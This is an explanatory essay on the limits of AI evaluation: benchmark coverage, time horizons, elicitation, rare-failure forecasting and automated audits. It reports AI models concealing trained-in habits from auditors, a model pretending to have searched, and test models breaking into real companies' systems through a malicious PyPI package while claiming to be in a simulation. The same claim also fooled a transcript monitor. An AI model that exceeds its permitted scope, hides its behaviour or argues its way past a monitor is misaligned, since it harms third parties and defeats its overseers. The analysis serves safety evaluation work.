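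DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model solves 90.5% of that benchmark. It solves 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, an olympiad benchmark where the required levels reach 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, so a benchmark's name is of little use in predicting how far a score on it will carry over to other problems.

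For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor of whether the model would solve an item, given the item's ratings. The table shows the AUC. The figures for individual models come from the 2025 preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues.

| Held out from the predictor | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
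| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Differences between benchmarks can inflate these scores. Each predictor deals with only one model, which rules out inflation from differences between strong and weak models. GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so a predictor can do well by distinguishing chemistry questions from date questions, without knowing which chemistry questions are hard. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC from 0.715 to 0.806, though this method can't rank tasks within a benchmark.

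Microsoft's web page *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. This figure seems to match the AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for random held-out items, but AUC is a different measure from accuracy, and those items came from tasks the predictor had already seen.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for o1 on new benchmarks to gaps in their test items, which leave out many combinations of demands and include few problems too hard for the best models. They expect predictions for new benchmarks to be about as good as those for familiar ones if the items covered the space of demands properly. Nobody has yet shown this, and the models they tested are now well behind the best available.

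### Ordering tasks by the time people need

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a task takes a person as the task's coordinate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success rate against human time. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. They found that the time horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

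The curve of success rate against task length falls slowly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which transcribes METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 61 hours) and an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. The curve is based on the assumption that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. These two points put that amount at about 0.41, which would mean 99% success at tasks of about 20 seconds. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would need many more very short tasks.

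Flight control engineers can sometimes check only the corners of an envelope, but an agent's success on tasks that take humans a long time doesn't show that it will succeed on shorter ones. Longer tasks are harder on average, yet an agent that completes a 12-hour task may well fail a 70-minute one, since it fails about a fifth of tasks of that length.

A model's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on another of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If the agent had an even chance on every task of that length, only about 3% of tasks would produce the same result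 all six times, so something other than length must decide most of these outcomes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI systems succeed on held-out tasks. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and held out whole families of related tasks so that near-copies couldn't help the prediction. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Accounting for this flat range improved the predictions, most clearly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

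Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time only weakly predicted AI performance on questions about videos and on a broad range of workplace tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems have difficulty with some simple spatial problems that people solve quickly, yet quickly finish some jobs that would take people an extremely long time.

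The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set and changed its testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The set still has too few long tasks, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Whether the gap is closing

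Some evaluators could argue that testing a general model, like testing a policy that flies or drives, leaves its performance between tests uncertain. General models have uneven abilities, and METR expects their time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Their scores also still fall on new variants of familiar problems, though less than they used to.

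Benchmarks can also lose their value. *FDE-Gym* (2026) mentions that Vals AI, a benchmarking company, no longer runs SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, on new models. Once a benchmark's items have entered the training data, testing a model on them is like testing a control policy only at the conditions it trained on. Zhou and colleagues suspect that SAT questions, on which GPT-4o scored 98%, were in its training data. A model's score on questions it trained on is almost no evidence of how it would do on similar new ones.

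One argument that scores do hold between test items is that a general model was trained on so much text that a new task will often resemble something in it, whereas a control policy may have trained at only a few settings. Evidence on sensitivity to wording fits this argument. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models are less sensitive than smaller ones, and that almost all models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than their base models. Giving the model a single worked example also reduces sensitivity substantially.

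Model rankings seem to hold between sets of test items better than scores do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared 25 leaderboard entries on tasks built from real-world records, such as accident reports, and on tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. The entries ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.99, but scores were 10.7 points lower on the adapted tasks. Testing on only one set would therefore have shown which models were better, but not how often they would fail on the other set.

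The optimists therefore have good evidence about averages and rankings on similar tasks, but much less about single tasks. GPT-5's results on tasks of the same length split into near-certain successes and near-certain failures. A stable ranking isn't enough for a safety claim, which usually requires the failure rate and sometimes requires ruling out failure on a particular kind of task.

### What a coverage report for a benchmark would contain

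EASA asks aviation developers which parts of the declared envelope their tests have exercised. A benchmark's authors could answer the same question in a report with five parts:

- the kinds of task the score is meant to cover, with the scales used to describe them and the limits on each scale
- the number of items in each bin of those scales, and a list of the empty bins
- the success rate in each bin, with its uncertainty
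- the share of items that a model passes in every variant, alongside its average accuracy
- the share of items that may have been in the training data, and how well the results predict held-out items

A description as detailed as ADeLe's has too many bins to cover them all, since 18 scales with six levels each make about 100 trillion. Pairwise coverage is more realistic. The 153 pairs of scales have 36 combinations of levels each, or 5,508 combinations, and one item covers 153 of them. The existing ratings of 16,108 items would be enough to list the missing combinations, and benchmark developers could then write items to cover them. Some combinations may be hard to cover, since the demands on several scales tend to rise together.

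No evaluator seems to publish a complete report of this kind. Zhou and colleagues come closest, with profiles of 20 benchmarks that show how many items fall at each level of each scale. They also checked whether each benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure. A benchmark passed if its items had an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on every claimed scale, and an average below 2 on all the others. None of the 20 passed. MedCalcBench, for example, is presented as a test of medical calculation, but its items varied most usefully in how much attention the text required.

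Other evaluators publish parts of such a report. METR plots each model's success rate on every task against the time the task takes humans, and states where its range ends. *FDE-Gym* varies the detail of the instructions, which most benchmarks leave fixed. It gives agents the same tasks at up to four levels of detail, from a fully specified problem to the client's original request. Only 20 of its tasks have results at every level, but an evaluator can use them to check whether an agent that passes with precise instructions still passes with vague ones.

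## What a capability test of a general AI model allows one to conclude

Even a complete coverage report would matter for only some of the claims based on a test. One set-up in which a general model succeeds reliably is enough to show that it can do a task, but showing that it cannot requires evidence about every set-up that anyone might try.

### Claims about one set-up and claims about all of them

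A set-up c consists of the prompt, the tools the model can use, its scaffold (the software that feeds it instructions and carries out its actions), any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Let s(c) be the model's success rate at a task in set-up c, and s* the rate that counts as being able to do it. Then

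- "can" means s(c) ≥ s* for at least one c
- "cannot" means s(c) < s* for every c.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This policy is safe throughout its envelope | Evidence about every operating point | One failure |
| This model can break into a company's network | One set-up in which it does so reliably | Evidence about every set-up |
| This model cannot break into a company's network | Evidence about every set-up | One set-up in which it does so reliably |
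| This model will not attack a system without permission | Evidence about every situation it will meet | One such attack |

A successful test shows that a general AI model can do the tested task, but not that it can do every task of that kind, since scores fall on new variants of familiar problems. A claim that the model cannot or will not do something also depends on conditions that nobody has tested. A control policy's declared envelope limits those conditions, but nothing similar limits the prompts and tools used with a general model, and people keep inventing new ones after the test.

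How reliably a model must succeed depends on what it is used for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least two of five independent attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would meet this rule 8% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would meet it 81% of the time. But an attacker who can make 300 attempts, and can see which one worked, has a 95% chance of success with a model that succeeds only 1% of the time.

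### Elicitation as a search

Elicitation is the search for the set-up c in which a model scores best. It works like the search for failures in a control policy, with s* − s(c) as the margin. A negative margin means the model's score s(c) has passed the threshold s*, so the evaluator has found the capability. If the search finds nothing, the best score so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

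McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much that bound changes with effort. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. The table shows average gains in percentage points. The gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

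| Benchmark | Raising the usual token budget | Answering repeatedly instead of once | Splitting the budget over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 (1 to 10 million) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 (7.3 to 10 million) | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 (16 to 30 million) | 14.4 | 2.8 |
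| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Separate attempts helped most on HealthBench, where an evaluator who had tried only larger budgets would have thought the models were close to their limit. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse with the budget split into ten short attempts than with one long attempt, although this result is based on only 12 problems.

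The scores count any correct submission, even one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks. Counting any correct submission suits a hacker better than a patient, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a patient has to choose between several answers.

Whether a model passes a cybersecurity test can depend on its token budget. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could. On 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. When a model fails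 one of these tasks, the results support the claim that it did not succeed with 50 million tokens and this scaffold, which is much weaker than the claim that it cannot succeed.

Better scaffolds raise scores too, though part of the gain may come from extra computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), an agent that stopped to report its difficulties did better on a set of interactive puzzles, but it also used more tokens in every comparison. It is hard to tell whether the extra tokens caused the better results or followed from them, because an agent that reaches more levels has more work to do.

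*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that strong models wrote for weaker ones, on tasks that involve working out what other people believe. Over 72 runs, the gains were large and reliable, but smaller when the model receiving the scaffold was already strong. It is therefore hard to conclude from a test that a model will never be able to do a task, because the model that will write the best scaffold for it may not exist yet.

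A safety framework that sets a capability threshold therefore needs a buffer for later elicitation. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of dangerous tasks with 10 million tokens, the threshold is 50%, and the score rises by 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Reaching the threshold would take about 320 times as many tokens. If the price of tokens fell tenfold each year, the buffer would last two and a half years for an attacker with a fixed budget, or less if someone wrote a better scaffold.

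### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Claims about behaviour are also limited by scale, because a developer may test a model on 1,000 dangerous requests and then deploy it to users who send billions. If the model passes all 1,000 tests, the developer can conclude from the zero-failure bound only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such requests will succeed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same tests by measuring how close each request came to producing a harmful answer. A model's replies vary at random, so a request that it refuses in one test might still succeed once in a million tries. They call this chance of success the request's elicitation probability, p, and it has much the same use as a safety margin.

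The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every request in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises, so −log p for the most dangerous of n requests shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests typically has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk to three quarters, and they assume it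 will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | Forecast p of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling any replies. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3,000-fold on average. The errors leaned towards caution, with only 34% of forecasts too low.

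These deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Extrapolating from 1,000 requests to a billion extends the line a thousand times further than that, based on ten points. It also assumes that unsampled requests belong to the same tail. If one request in 10 million contains a phrase that reliably unlocks the model, the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not reveal it, just as the grid did not reveal the failure region between its points. Jones and colleagues add that real attackers adapt to the model, which changes the distribution of requests.

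Any forecast of how often a model will show a behavior depends heavily on the distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied subset simulation to language models, looking for replies of at least 20,000 tokens. The prompts were random strings built from a chosen model's vocabulary. One Nvidia model gave replies this long to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.93% of prompts built from another model's. Neither figure estimates how often this happens to users, who rarely type random word fragments.

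OpenAI draws its prompts from real use instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live system closely enough.

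For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and that old conversations can't show what a model will do with abilities its predecessor lacked. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

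### AI agents as auditors

Developers increasingly use AI agents to question a model and look for misbehaviour that nobody has specified in advance. To measure how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these habits. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each version 16 times and could name up to ten suspected habits per run.

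The agent identified the habit in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best of 12 additional tools, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. For models trained on examples of the habit and then trained more thoroughly to hide it, the average identification rate was 22.2%, and no tool raised the rate by more than about two percentage points. If the initial probability that a model has a hidden habit is 50%, finding nothing lowers it to 30% when the audit detects such habits 58% of the time, but only to 44% when it detects them 22% of the time.

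The agent did well when a habit appeared in most of a model's replies. It rarely identified models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. Another tool had the target model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In other cases the agent misread the evidence it had or never used the tool it was given.

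More capable agents will probably do better than Haiku 4.5, and real misbehaviour may be harder to find than a habit that researchers trained in deliberately. The agents also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, ten suspicions about a harmless model would all be false alarms. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that in audits of misuse, existing agents may refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, which makes the target look safer than it is.

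In one encouraging case from real use, Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught a new behavior in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

### Cybersecurity tests with a real internet connection

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

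In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that this was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic had audited its models before release, but never in a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Nobody had thought to vary the internet connection, just as nobody had thought to vary air temperature for the imagined takeoff component.

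Anthropic found the failure easily once it knew which condition to test. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in use. Still, a failure rate anywhere near 82% means the audits missed a large failure region because they never covered that part of the space.

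Anthropic also tested conditions close to the original ones by restarting the models partway through an incident and editing the evidence available to them. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns, so it would have been a mistake to judge the model by the single run in which it stopped.

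In a further experiment, Anthropic built a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of eight Claude models attempted the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had fine-tuned to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The fine-tuned model's result shows that the other models' failure to attempt the attack is poor evidence that they lack the ability.

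Closing the connection would not prevent every incident of this kind. In a separate AISI test, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Safeguards, monitoring and staged release

Many developers would reply that they never meant to rely on tests alone. A general model has no declared envelope, so a demand to cover it would leave evaluators arguing about an arbitrary list of conditions. A developer can also do things that an aircraft maker can't, such as block a single dangerous reply, release the model to a few customers first, or withdraw it within hours. On this view, money for covering more conditions would be better spent on safeguards that work under any conditions.

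The incidents partly support this. The models ran without the safeguards that protect released products, because those safeguards would have interrupted legitimate cybersecurity tests. Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. Its programming tool has a separate safeguard that checks each action before the model carries it out, and this would have stopped two.

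Experience with a model in use is also evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Like Waymo's mileage, though, this evidence came too late to justify the original release. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't count on being able to monitor the model or withdraw it.

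Layers of protection also help less if the same thing defeats several of them. If tests miss 10% of dangerous behaviours and a monitor misses 10%, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors overlap completely. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed from the transcript.

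The developers are right that nobody can test every condition in which people will use a general model. A monitor can also fail under untested conditions, but its job is narrow enough for an evaluator to list many of them, including transcripts in which the model argues that its actions are harmless. Anthropic replayed an attack that had already reached real systems and discovered that this argument worked on its monitor.
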